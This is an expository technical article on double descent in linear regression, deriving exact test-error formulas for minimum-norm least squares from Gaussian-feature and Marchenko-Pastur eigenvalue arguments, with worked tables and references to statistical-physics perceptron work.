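# Exactly solvable linear models of double descent: from the perceptrons of statistical physics to high-dimensional regression

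## The linear model, its test error and the point of exact fit

Double descent is a pattern in a fitted model's error on new data. As the model gains parameters, the error falls, climbs to a peak near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. The name comes from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2019), who wanted to explain why neural networks that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well. A complete theory of the curve for such networks is still missing, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Linear regression has the same curve, which takes only a page or two of mathematics to derive. *From Approximation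 to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls it one of the cleanest solvable examples.

### Least squares and the minimum-norm solution

Linear regression predicts a number y, the label, from a list of p numbers x = (x₁, …, x_p), the features. The label might be the price of a house and the features its floor area, its age and so on. The standard model supposes that the label comes from a fixed weight vector β, which nobody knows, plus noise:

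y = x·β + ε, where x·β = x₁β₁ + … + x_pβ_p.

The noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². A learner with n examples, each a pair (x, y), tries to recover β by choosing weights w. Physicists call β the teacher and w the student.

Least squares chooses the w that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the predictions x·w and the labels. Fitting all n examples exactly means solving n equations in p unknowns. When p < n, the noise makes these equations inconsistent, and a single w comes closest to satisfying them all. When p = n, there is normally one w that satisfies every equation. When p > n, there are infinitely many, and they form a flat set of dimension p − n. Statisticians call an exact fit interpolation, and the value of p at which the model first fits every label, here p = n, is the interpolation threshold.

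Above the threshold, least squares does not determine a unique w. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the least-squares solution with the smallest squared length ‖w‖² = w₁² + … + w_p². For a single training example with features (1, 2) and label 5, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit exactly, with squared lengths 25, 10 and 5. The minimum-norm solution is (1, 2), which points in the same direction as the features because the minimum-norm solution is always a weighted sum of the training inputs.

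Let X be the matrix with one row per example and y the vector of labels. Below the threshold, the weights are w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and above it they are w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Both cases can be written as w = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, so physicists call this the pseudo-inverse solution. Statisticians call it "ridgeless" because ridge regression, which penalises the length of the weights, gives the same w in the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

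The choice looks arbitrary until one asks what a training algorithm does. Gradient descent starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

w ← w + t Xᵀ(y − Xw), with t the step size.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a short proof that gradient descent started from w = 0 converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xw), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a sum. If the step size t is no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the weights converge to a least-squares solution. Only one least-squares solution is a weighted sum of the inputs. If there were two, they would make the same predictions on the training data,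 so their difference would be perpendicular to every input. The difference would also be a weighted sum of the inputs, so it would have to be zero. Any other least-squares solution equals this one plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras it is longer.

The exact fit that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. In the example above, gradient descent from zero travels along the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2). If it starts from (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the features, it keeps that part and stops at (3, 1). Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, note that gradient descent with very small steps generally ends at the exact fit closest to its start. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, calculated the effect on test error for noise-free labels. If the random starting weights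 have variance w₀² relative to the teacher's, then above the threshold the final error is (1 + w₀²) times the error from a zero start, however long training lasts. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which the weights never change a frozen subspace.

### Test error, bias and variance

The test error is the mean of (y₀ − x₀·w)² over new examples (x₀, y₀), which carry noise of their own. Since y₀ − x₀·w = x₀·(β − w) + ε₀, even perfect weights leave an error of σ². Subtracting that unavoidable part gives the excess error. It has a particularly simple form when the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, here 1. If one squares x₀·(β − w) and averages, the products of different features drop out and each squared feature contributes 1, so

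excess error = ‖w − β‖².

The excess error is the squared distance between student and teacher. The literature uses "risk" for both the excess error and the test error, which makes formulas from different papers easy to confuse. Hastie and colleagues use it for the excess error, whereas *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) uses it for the test error, so its curve is higher by σ².

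The fitted weights w depend on the training set. Suppose we collected many training sets of the same size, fitted the model to each and averaged the weights. The squared distance from this average to β is the bias, and the mean squared distance of the individual fits from the average is the variance. The mean excess error is the sum of the two.

Below the threshold (p < n), the fitted weights average to β over the noise, so all the excess error is variance. Above it, some error remains even after averaging over the noise. The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the n training inputs, so it can recover only the part of β that lies in the n-dimensional subspace they span. For Gaussian features, the missing part has mean squared length (1 − n/p)‖β‖².

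Papers differ in how they divide this loss between bias and variance, though the total error is the same. Hastie and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and average only over the noise, which makes the whole loss bias. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) also averages over the inputs, as in the definition above. The bias is then (1 − n/p)²‖β‖², and the rest of the loss counts as variance because the part of β that is lost depends on the inputs. With twice as many parameters as examples, the bias is ½‖β‖² under the first convention and ¼‖β‖² under the second.

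### The U-shaped curve and the double descent curve

Textbooks draw test error against model size as a U-shaped curve. A model with too few parameters misses structure in the data, and one with too many fits the noise. The best size, which Belkin and colleagues call the "sweet spot", lies in between. On this view, an exact fit to noisy data is a sign that the model is too large.

The 2018 paper extended the horizontal axis past the point of exact fit. One of its experiments is a linear regression. A set of fixed random waves turns each image of a handwritten digit into features, and least squares fits only the weights on those features, taking the minimum-norm solution where there is more than one. With 10,000 training images, the test error followed the U and then rose sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak it fell again, to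 below the bottom of the U. The length of the fitted weight vector peaked in the same place. Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to the fall in this length, because a larger set of features allows more exact fits and so a shorter one.

Polynomial fitting gives a smaller example, without noise or random features. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to samples of tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. A polynomial of degree 50 is linear in its 51 coefficients, so degree 50 is the interpolation threshold. At that degree, the largest error between the sample points exceeds 10⁷. The error falls again as the degree goes from 50 to 58, though it never approaches zero.

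Both curves are plotted against the number of parameters, with the number of examples fixed. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, call them feature curves and distinguish them from learning curves, which hold the model fixed and vary the number of examples. Most of the early physics work, from 1989 on, concerned learning curves. The two kinds run in opposite directions because adding parameters moves a model towards an exact fit, while adding examples moves it away from one.

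A peak on a feature curve marks one particular model size to avoid, while a peak on a learning curve means that collecting more data can make predictions worse. Nakkiran takes 1,000 parameters, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, and finds that the test error falls, rises to a peak at 1,000 examples and then keeps falling. His large-size formula gives an excess error of about 0.19 with 900 examples and about 1 with 990. Ignoring the data and setting every weight to zero also gives an excess error of 1.

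The learning curve is also simpler to define than the feature curve, because the teacher and student stay the same along it. A feature curve also requires an assumption about the features that smaller models omit. If the labels depend only on the p features in the model, the bias is already zero below the threshold and extra parameters only add variance, so there is no first descent.

In either case, the ratio of parameters to examples matters most. From here on, n is the number of examples and p is the number of parameters, with γ = p/n and α = n/p = 1/γ. The threshold is at γ = α = 1, and models with more parameters than examples have γ > 1 and α < 1. Many sources use these symbols differently, and physics papers often use p for the number of examples.

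| Work | Examples | Parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues | n | p | γ = p/n |
| Belkin, Hsu and Xu | n | p | α = p/n |
| Nakkiran | n | d | γ = n/d |
| Krogh and Hertz | p | N | α = p/N |
| Advani and colleagues | P | N | α = P/N |

### The smallest case

The peak is already there with one example and one parameter. The label is y = xβ + ε, the exact fit is w = y/x, and so

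w − β = ε/x.

Let x follow the standard normal distribution. The mean squared error in the weight is σ² times the mean of 1/x², which is infinite because x can land arbitrarily close to zero. It lies within 0.01 of zero about 0.8% of the time, and 1/x² is then at least 10,000, so these draws add at least 80σ² to the mean. Draws within 0.001 of zero are ten times rarer, but 1/x² is then at least 1,000,000, so they add at least 800σ². This lower bound grows without limit as the interval around zero shrinks. Any single training set still gives a finite error, but the average over training sets diverges, and a simulation of this case produces mostly moderate errors with an occasional enormous one.

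Now keep the one parameter and take n examples. Least squares gives

w − β = (x₁ε₁ + … + x_nε_n) / (x₁² + … + x_n²),

where the subscripts now number the examples. For given inputs its mean square is σ²/S, with S = x₁² + … + x_n². For S to be tiny, all n inputs must be close to zero at once, which gets rapidly less likely as n grows. The probability density of S is proportional to s^(n/2−1) e^(−s/2), and an integration by parts shows that the mean of 1/S is 1/(n − 2) when n is above 2. The mean squared error is therefore σ²/(n − 2). It is infinite at n = 2 as well, σ² at n = 3 and σ²/10 at n = 12.

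With one example and p parameters instead, the minimum-norm solution is w = x·(y/‖x‖²). Its noise part is xε/‖x‖², with squared length ε²/‖x‖². Here ‖x‖² is again a sum of squares of independent normal numbers, this time p of them, so the noise contributes σ²/(p − 2) on average. Extra parameters therefore reduce the noise's contribution exactly as extra examples do. To fit an error ε in the label, the weights must produce a prediction of size ε from x, and a longer x lets smaller weights do this.

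They do nothing for the signal, however. With one example the fit captures only a fraction 1/p of the squared length of β, and the full excess error is

(1 − 1/p)‖β‖² + σ²/(p − 2).

As p grows, the noise term vanishes and the first term approaches ‖β‖², the error of setting every weight to zero. If the noise variance σ² is at least ‖β‖², the error falls towards ‖β‖² without going below it. If the noise is weaker, the error drops below ‖β‖² and then climbs back towards it. With ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the error is infinite at p = 2, about 0.68 at p = 3 and about 0.90 at p = 10.

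A model is exactly solvable when expressions like these give its test error at every point of the curve, including the peak. Much of learning theory instead proves upper bounds on the test error. A bound can be true but far above the actual error, and then it cannot locate a peak or establish that the error falls beyond it. A formula such as σ²/(n − 2) gives a specific value at every n, so a simulation can refute it.

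Exact formulas for the test error require assumptions about the data. Belkin, Hsu and Xu's formula holds at any finite n and p but requires Gaussian features. Hastie and colleagues allow a much wider class of features, but their formula becomes exact only as n and p go to infinity at a fixed ratio. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives both finite-size and limiting formulas for a different kind of input, random pieces of the discrete Fourier transform matrix.

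## Computing the curve exactly for Gaussian features

The noise terms in the smallest case, σ²/(n − 2) for one parameter and σ²/(p − 2) for one example, are special cases of a formula that covers every n and p. Long before anyone spoke of double descent, Breiman and Freedman (1983) derived the half for p at most n in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, because they needed it to find the number of features that minimises the test error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu kept the same Gaussian model and derived the error for p above n. The derivation needs little more than Pythagoras's theorem, a symmetry argument and the mean of 1/S from the smallest case.

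There are D independent standard normal features. The label is y = x·β + ε as before, where β has D entries and the noise ε is normal. The learner fits the weights of only p features to n examples by minimum-norm least squares and sets the other weights to zero. When p < D, the model is misspecified, because it leaves out features on which the labels depend.

### Omitted features act as extra noise

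Write β_in for the weights of the p features in the model and β_out for the weights of the rest, and split x in the same way. The label is then

y = x_in·β_in + η, where η = x_out·β_out + ε.

The learner never sees x_out. Since the features are independent, η is unrelated to x_in, and as a sum of independent normal terms it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance

v = ‖β_out‖² + σ².

For the fit, then, leaving out features is the same as having noisier labels. Any result for a model that omits nothing carries over once v replaces σ². If w now stands for the p fitted weights,

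test error = v + the mean of ‖w − β_in‖².

Omitted features therefore add ‖β_out‖² to the error of even the best possible weights, and they also make the fitted weights less accurate.

### Lost signal and amplified noise

Let X be the n × p matrix of the included features, so that the labels are y = Xβ_in + η and the fitted weights are w = X⁺y. Substituting one into the other gives

w − β_in = (X⁺X − I)β_in + X⁺η.

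When p is at most n, X⁺X is the identity matrix I and only the noise term X⁺η remains. When p exceeds n, X⁺X projects onto the span of the training inputs. The signal term is then, up to sign, the component of β_in perpendicular to that span. The noise term lies within the span, so the squared lengths of the two terms add.

Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so their span is equally likely to point any way in the p-dimensional space. We can choose perpendicular axes so that n of them lie in the span and p − n outside it. The squared coordinates of β_in along these axes add up to ‖β_in‖² and all have the same mean, ‖β_in‖²/p. The lost signal, which is the part of β_in outside the span, therefore has mean squared length (1 − n/p)‖β_in‖².

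The noise term depends on the columns of X⁺. Column i is the weight vector that the minimum-norm fit would produce if the label of example i were 1 and every other label were 0, so it is also the change in the weights per unit of error in that label. The vector X⁺η is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its own η_i. Since the η_i are independent with variance v, the mean squared length of X⁺η is v times the sum of the squared lengths of the columns.

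Suppose p is greater than n, and let r be the part of input x_i that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 training inputs. A weight vector that predicts 0 on those other inputs must be perpendicular to them, so the shortest one that also predicts 1 on x_i is r/‖r‖², with squared length 1/‖r‖². If x_i is nearly a linear combination of the other inputs, r is short and the weights have to be large.

Now r is what remains of a p-dimensional normal vector after the removal of n − 1 directions, so ‖r‖² is a sum of p − n + 1 squares of independent standard normal numbers. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is above 2 and an infinite mean otherwise. With k = p − n + 1 the mean is 1/(p − n − 1), and the n columns together give

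sum of squared lengths = n/(p − n − 1) on average, for p ≥ n + 2.

For p below n, the same argument works with rows and columns exchanged. The squared length of row j of X⁺ is 1/‖c‖², where c is the part of feature j's column of n values that is perpendicular to the columns of the other p − 1 features. Here ‖c‖² is a sum of n − p + 1 squares, and its reciprocal has mean 1/(n − p − 1), so the squared lengths of the p rows add up to p/(n − p − 1) on average for p ≤ n − 2. With 40 examples and 38 features, a feature's column has a mean squared length of 40, but the part perpendicular to the other 37 columns has a mean squared length of only 3, and least squares has to estimate the feature's weight from that part.

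For Gaussian data, statisticians usually shorten the calculation by using the fact that XᵀX follows a Wishart distribution, and textbooks give the mean of its inverse. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) gives the mean trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹ below the threshold and of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ above it. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) uses the same mean inverse for features with any covariance matrix Σ. Σ cancels out of the test error below the threshold, though not above it, because coefficients are hard to estimate in directions where the inputs vary little, but those directions also matter little for predictions. Below the threshold, the noise term is therefore σ²p/(n − p − 1) even when the Gaussian features are correlated, provided the model omits no relevant features.

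### The theorem

Adding the pieces gives the test error, averaged over training sets:

- for p ≤ n − 2: (‖β_out‖² + σ²) · (1 + p/(n − p − 1))
- for p = n − 1, n and n + 1: infinite
- for p ≥ n + 2: ‖β_in‖² · (1 − n/p) + (‖β_out‖² + σ²) · (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

With p = 1 or n = 1 and no omitted features, the noise terms reduce to those of the smallest case. The mean is infinite at three model sizes because the squared length of the perpendicular part, r or c, is then a sum of only one or two squares. At p = n − 1, the mean is infinite even though the model cannot yet fit every label.

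The peak can occur without noise in the labels. If σ = 0 but the model omits features, v is still positive, and the factor that produces the peak multiplies only v. A model with no noise and no omitted features has no peak, since it recovers β exactly once n reaches p.

On the amount of amplification, one can say more than the average. Luan and colleagues prove that, for any given training set, adding a feature always increases the noise amplification as long as p stays at or below n. Beyond n, if the features are isotropic, adding one never increases it. They use this to define a new count of a model's degrees of freedom, which they choose so that 2σ²/n times the count is the contribution of the noise to the gap between test error and training error. The classical count is p up to the threshold and n for every model that fits exactly, however large. The new count averages

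- p/2 · (1 + n/(n − p − 1)) below the threshold
- n(p − 1)/(2(p − n − 1)) above it

With 40 examples, a model with 60 parameters has about 62 degrees of freedom by this count, and a model with 100 parameters has about 34. An ordinary least-squares fit with 21 parameters also has about 34, so in this sense the largest model is fairly simple. When the features are correlated, the count can rise as parameters are added beyond the threshold. But when Luan and colleagues drew 10,000 random correlation matrices, with 20 examples and up to 100 features, the count fell in 98% of the steps there from one model size to the next.

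Every stage of the derivation uses the Gaussian assumption. It makes the omitted features independent of the included ones, gives the inputs no preferred direction and determines the distribution of ‖r‖². The assumption is hard to relax while keeping the formula exact, because Maxwell proved that independent features with no preferred direction must be Gaussian. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) makes this point, proves the theorem again as a step towards a more general one, and notes that such features are often not useful in practice.

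For other features the formula is an approximation. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 100 examples with 50 correlated features and found that the theoretical noise term was extremely accurate for normal features and very accurate for uniformly distributed ones. For long-tailed features (a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom), the actual value was quite a bit higher than the formula's, because the noise term depends on an average of reciprocals, which occasional extreme inputs can change substantially.

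### A worked curve in the number of parameters

Belkin, Hsu and Xu illustrate the theorem with n = 40 examples, D = 100 features, signal strength ‖β‖² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.04. The features enter the model in random order, so a model with p features contains p/100 of the signal on average. This gives ‖β_in‖² = p/100 and v = 1.04 − p/100. Above the threshold p = 40, the lost signal is (p − 40)/100.

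| p | Lost signal | v | Multiplier of v | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.84 | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 0 | 0.66 | 39 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | | | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 41 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.68 | 0.67 |

At p = 38 the effective noise v is 0.66, of which 0.04 is label noise and the rest comes from the 62 omitted features. As p rises past the threshold, v and its multiplier both shrink, while the lost signal grows by only 0.01 for each added feature. The error falls below that of the empty model at p = 73 and reaches its minimum, 0.67, when the model includes all 100 features. Most of that remaining error is lost signal, because a fit to 40 examples can recover only 40% of the squared length of a random β in 100 dimensions.

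This curve has no first descent. Up to the threshold, every added feature makes the mean error worse, and the lowest point on that side is p = 0. To see why, compare the error at p and at p + 1. By the theorem, adding feature j to a model with p < n − 2 features lowers the error only if

β_j² > v/(n − p − 1).

For the empty model in the example, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1.04/39, or about 0.027. A feature picked at random has an average squared weight of 0.01, which is too small to offset the variance it adds. The threshold rises as p approaches n.

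Past the threshold the mean error falls steadily with p, so the best model in random order is either the empty one or the full one. Setting the two errors against each other gives Belkin, Hsu and Xu's condition. The full model wins if

‖β‖²/σ² > D/(D − n − 1).

Here the right-hand side is 100/59, about 1.7, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 25. If σ² were 1, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 1, and the full model's test error would be 2.28, compared with 2 for a model that always predicts zero.

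The advantage of the largest model also depends on there being no irrelevant features. In *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, Ullah and Welsh (2024) add features unrelated to the label to a model that already contains every relevant one. As the number of irrelevant features grows, the minimum-norm fit spreads its weights over more of them, the weights on the relevant features shrink towards zero, and the test error approaches that of the empty model. In the example, adding 100 irrelevant features to the 100 relevant ones would raise the test error from 0.67 to 0.85, and adding 900 would raise it to about 1.00, close to the limit of 1.04.

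Ullah and Welsh's simulations have 50 examples and 25, 50 or 75 relevant features. The best model was below the threshold with 25 relevant features and above it with 75. They conclude that what matters is getting the right amount of shrinkage, whether or not it comes from a large model. I would add that the results for 25 and 75 are easy to see from the theorem, since a model well below the threshold can include all 25 relevant features, but no model below it can include all 75.

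### Random and prescient order

Adding features in random order represents a learner that doesn't know which features matter. Belkin, Hsu and Xu contrast this with what they call "prescient" selection, which adds features in decreasing order of β_j² and which Breiman and Freedman also studied. Belkin, Hsu and Xu's example keeps n = 40, D = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04 but makes β_j² proportional to 1/j², so the most useful feature has 61% of the signal.

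This order does produce the textbook U-shaped curve. By the theorem, the test error drops from 1.04 at p = 0 to 0.44 with a single feature and to about 0.12 at p = 14. The rule for adding a feature puts the minimum there because the fourteenth feature's squared weight, 0.0031, is just above the threshold of 0.0030, while the fifteenth's, 0.0027, is below it. The error then climbs to 1.9 at p = 38 and is infinite at p = 39.

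The error also descends a second time, but this descent is much less useful. The error falls to about 0.44 near p = 53, then rises to 0.67 at p = 100, where the order of the features no longer matters. Features that enter late carry almost no signal, so beyond p = 53 they behave much like Ullah and Welsh's useless ones. The best model has 14 parameters for 40 examples, and its error is less than a fifth of the full model's.

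The same theorem therefore supports opposite advice, depending on what is known about the features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu distinguish scientific applications, where researchers choose features because they understand the problem, from applications with very many individually weak features, and they recommend using all the features only in the latter. Prescient order is an idealisation, since sorting the features by β_j² requires knowing β, which the learner is trying to estimate.

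Breiman and Freedman concluded that the best number of features is a small fraction of the number of examples. Fourteen out of 40, or 35%, is not so small, but the fraction falls as the number of examples grows. If the list of features were infinite, with weights decreasing at the same 1/j² rate, the best model for 4,000 examples would have about 230 features, or 6%.

A learner does not need to know v to apply the formula for p below n, because the training residuals supply an estimate. The sum of squared residuals, RSS, has mean (n − p)v, whether the errors come from noise or from omitted features. Dividing by n − p and multiplying by 1 + p/(n − p − 1), which equals (n − 1)/(n − p − 1), gives an unbiased estimate of the test error:

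RSS · (n − 1) / ((n − p)(n − p − 1)).

Rosset and Tibshirani identify this as the S_p criterion, which goes back to Tukey in 1967. Breiman and Freedman showed that picking the p with the lowest S_p is asymptotically optimal as the number of features grows. At p = n the residuals are all zero and the expression becomes 0/0. Statisticians using S_p therefore could not compare models beyond the threshold and had little reason to look there.

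### A worked curve in the number of examples

The theorem also gives the learning curve. Take p = D = 100, so that the model omits nothing, and again ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The excess error is

- (1 − n/100) + 0.04 · n/(99 − n) for n ≤ 98
- 0.04 · 100/(n − 101) for n ≥ 102

| n | Lost signal | Amplified noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
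| 90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 3.92 | 3.94 |
| 99 to 101 | | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Going from 80 examples to 98 multiplies the excess error by more than ten. Before the peak, the mean error is lowest at n = 79, and a learner with 79 examples needs at least 33 more to reduce it.

Nakkiran singled out this effect in 2019, noting that it was already implicit in the theoretical work on double descent, most of which varied the size of the model. He explains it as an unfamiliar form of the trade-off between bias and variance. When a model has more parameters than examples, more data lower the bias but can raise the variance. Each new example adds a dimension to the span of the inputs and so recovers another 1/p of the signal, here 0.01, at every n. The increase in the noise term grows with n, from about 0.002 for the fifty-first example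 to 0.055 for the ninety-first.

The increase again comes from the short part of the new input that is perpendicular to the earlier inputs. With 90 examples already in a 100-dimensional space, a new input has squared length about 100, of which only about 10 lies outside the span of the others. To fit the new label without changing the fit to the other 90, the weights have to change along this short part alone, so the change must be correspondingly large. Nakkiran describes the new example as adding rank to the data in a very fragile way.

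Setting the derivative of the excess error to zero shows where the rise begins. For large p it is at about

n = p(1 − σ/‖β‖).

With σ = 0.2 and ‖β‖ = 1 this is 80, and for Nakkiran's case of 1,000 parameters and σ = 0.1 it is 900. The mean error rises from the first example if the noise is as strong as the signal, and never rises if there is no noise.

Extra data cannot reduce the information available to the learner, which could always ignore some examples. In this case, fitting only 79 of the 98 examples would reduce the mean excess error from 3.94 to 0.37. The error is high because the learner must fit the data exactly when an exact fit is barely possible. A suitable amount of weight decay fixes this without discarding any data. A few very bad training sets can dominate the mean, but the effect is not limited to the mean. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*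 (2020) derives the distribution of the error and confirms the effect, under certain assumptions, by comparing confidence intervals at different sample sizes.

Nakkiran's formulas are approximations for large p and n, with p − n where the exact ones have p − n − 1. For p = 100, the difference is small at n = 80, where the approximation gives an excess error of 0.36 and the exact formula gives 0.37. At n = 98 the approximation gives 1.98, about half the true mean, and at n = 99 it gives 3.97, while the true mean is infinite. For p = 1,000, the two formulas agree to within about 1% at n = 900, and the range of n where they differ noticeably becomes a smaller fraction of the curve as p grows.

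## Computing the curve in the large-size limit from eigenvalues

Nakkiran's approximations become exact when n and p go to infinity with their ratio fixed, because the 1 in p − n − 1 becomes negligible. Physicists call this the thermodynamic limit. Around 1990 they solved linear regression in this limit, calling the model a linear perceptron, which is a neural network with one layer of weights whose output is the weighted sum x·w. Their solution requires only the eigenvalues of one matrix built from the training inputs, and the features need not be Gaussian.

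Physicists first studied how long a one-layer perceptron takes to learn. Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson (1989), in *Phase transitions in simple learning*, treated training as a problem in statistical dynamics and calculated the learning time for random patterns. With no constraint on the weights, they found a transition where the number of patterns equals the number of weights. Opper (1989), in *Learning in neural networks*, found that the learning time diverges as (1 − α)⁻² when α, the ratio of patterns to weights, approaches 1. *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* (1991) derives the learning time of a simple network from an eigenvalue spectrum, which also determines the test error.

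### One small regression for each direction

The eigenvalues are those of the input correlation matrix A = XᵀX/p, whose p eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. The eigenvalue a_i is the sum of the squared components of the n training inputs along direction i, divided by p. It measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction, and it is zero if no training input has any component there.

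Along these directions the regression splits into separate problems. If one multiplies the inputs' components along two different eigenvectors and sums over the training set, the result is zero, so least squares can fit the weight along each direction without regard to the others. Each fit is then the one-parameter regression of the smallest case, whose mean squared error was σ²/S. A direction with a positive eigenvalue contributes σ²/S_i = σ²/(p a_i). A direction with eigenvalue zero has no data at all, so the minimum-norm solution sets its weight to zero and loses the component β_i of the teacher. Altogether,

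excess error = (sum of β_i² where a_i = 0) + (1/p) · (sum of σ²/a_i where a_i > 0).

Advani and colleagues obtain the same two parts by following gradient descent from zero weights until training ends. When the features are isotropic, β favors no eigenvector, so each β_i² averages ‖β‖²/p and the first part is ‖β‖² times the fraction of eigenvalues that are zero. The second part is the amplified noise, which the Gaussian calculation summed over features. When p is below n, that sum and the sum over eigenvalues both equal σ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

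### Where the eigenvalues lie

In the large-size limit the eigenvalues of A fill a fixed interval with a fixed density:

ρ(a) = √((a₊ − a)(a − a₋)) / (2πa) for a between a₋ and a₊, with a± = (1 ± √α)².

If α < 1, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are also zero, because n inputs span only n of the p directions. Marchenko and Pastur published this law, now named after them, in 1967. Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson's calculation yields it too, and Krogh and Hertz used it in 1990 to calculate test error.

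With 100 examples per parameter, the eigenvalues lie between 81 and 121. The data cover every direction about equally well, so least squares estimates the parameters accurately in all of them. The interval is much wider in relative terms when α is close to 1. The table below also gives the noise term of the excess error in units of σ². This term is the average of 1/a over all p directions, with zero eigenvalues contributing nothing.

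| α = n/p | γ = p/n | Zero eigenvalues | Range of the others | Noise term / σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.086 to 2.91 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 20% | 0.011 to 3.59 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 to 4 | infinite |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | none | 0.014 to 4.49 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | none | 0.17 to 5.83 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | none | 4.68 to 17.3 | 0.11 |

The noise term is the same at α and 1/α because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so swapping the numbers of examples and parameters does not change it.

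A small eigenvalue amplifies noise because the inputs barely vary along its direction, so a slight error in the labels produces a large error in the fitted weight. At α = 1 the lower edge of the density reaches zero, and close to zero the density is about 1/(π√a). The fraction of eigenvalues below a small value a is therefore about (2/π)√a. The smallest of p eigenvalues lies where this fraction is about 1/p, so it is of order 1/p², and its direction alone contributes an error of order pσ². With 1,000 examples and 1,000 parameters, that one direction can add something like 1,000σ² to the excess error.

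On either side of α = 1, a gap opens between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Advani and colleagues call this an eigengap and note that a large one protects against overfitting. Many eigenvalues are still zero when α < 1, but they do no harm when labels are noisy, because the fit can't absorb label errors along directions in which the inputs have no component. In the second descent, as α falls further, the nonzero eigenvalues gather around 1. The training inputs are then nearly perpendicular to one another, each with a squared length of about p, and the noise in each label is spread over a long vector.

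The gap also explains the early results on learning time. Gradient descent needs a time proportional to 1/a₋ to converge. Close to α = 1, the lower edge a₋ is about (1 − α)²/4, so this time grows as (1 − α)⁻², which agrees with Opper's exponent.

The calculation is still in use. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, ask how similar two networks become when they learn from separate training sets with the same teacher. Their solvable case is a linear network with one hidden layer, which is equivalent to linear regression in what it can compute. By averaging over the same eigenvalue density, they find that for α > 1 the correlation between the two networks' learned weights is

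SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)),

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/σ². For a ratio of 5 the correlation is 0.83 at α = 2, 0.56 at α = 1.25 and zero at α = 1, where noise swamps what the two networks have in common. The derivation assumes that both training sets have the same eigenvectors, which independent training sets do not, but simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units agree with the theory.

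### Learning with and without noise

If the labels contain no noise, small eigenvalues do not matter for the final error. Least squares recovers the weight along every direction whose eigenvalue is positive, however small it is, and only the zero eigenvalues cost anything. In 1990 Krogh and Hertz obtained the resulting error for a teacher with ‖β‖² = 1:

- 1 − α for α < 1
- 0 for α > 1

The error falls in a straight line as the number of examples grows, reaches zero at α = 1 and stays there. The curve has a kink at this threshold but no peak. Krogh and Hertz describe the kink as a phase transition from imperfect to perfect generalisation. Their inputs were strings of +1 and −1. There are about 10³⁰ such strings of length 100, and 100 examples are normally enough to predict the label of every one.

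Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, found that the transition to perfect generalisation at α = 1 occurs only if the training labels have no errors. When the teacher makes errors, the network overfits, and its test error starts to rise after a finite training time. Label noise does not change the signal part of the error. It adds σ² times the last column of the table, which is infinite at α = 1, where the signal part vanishes.

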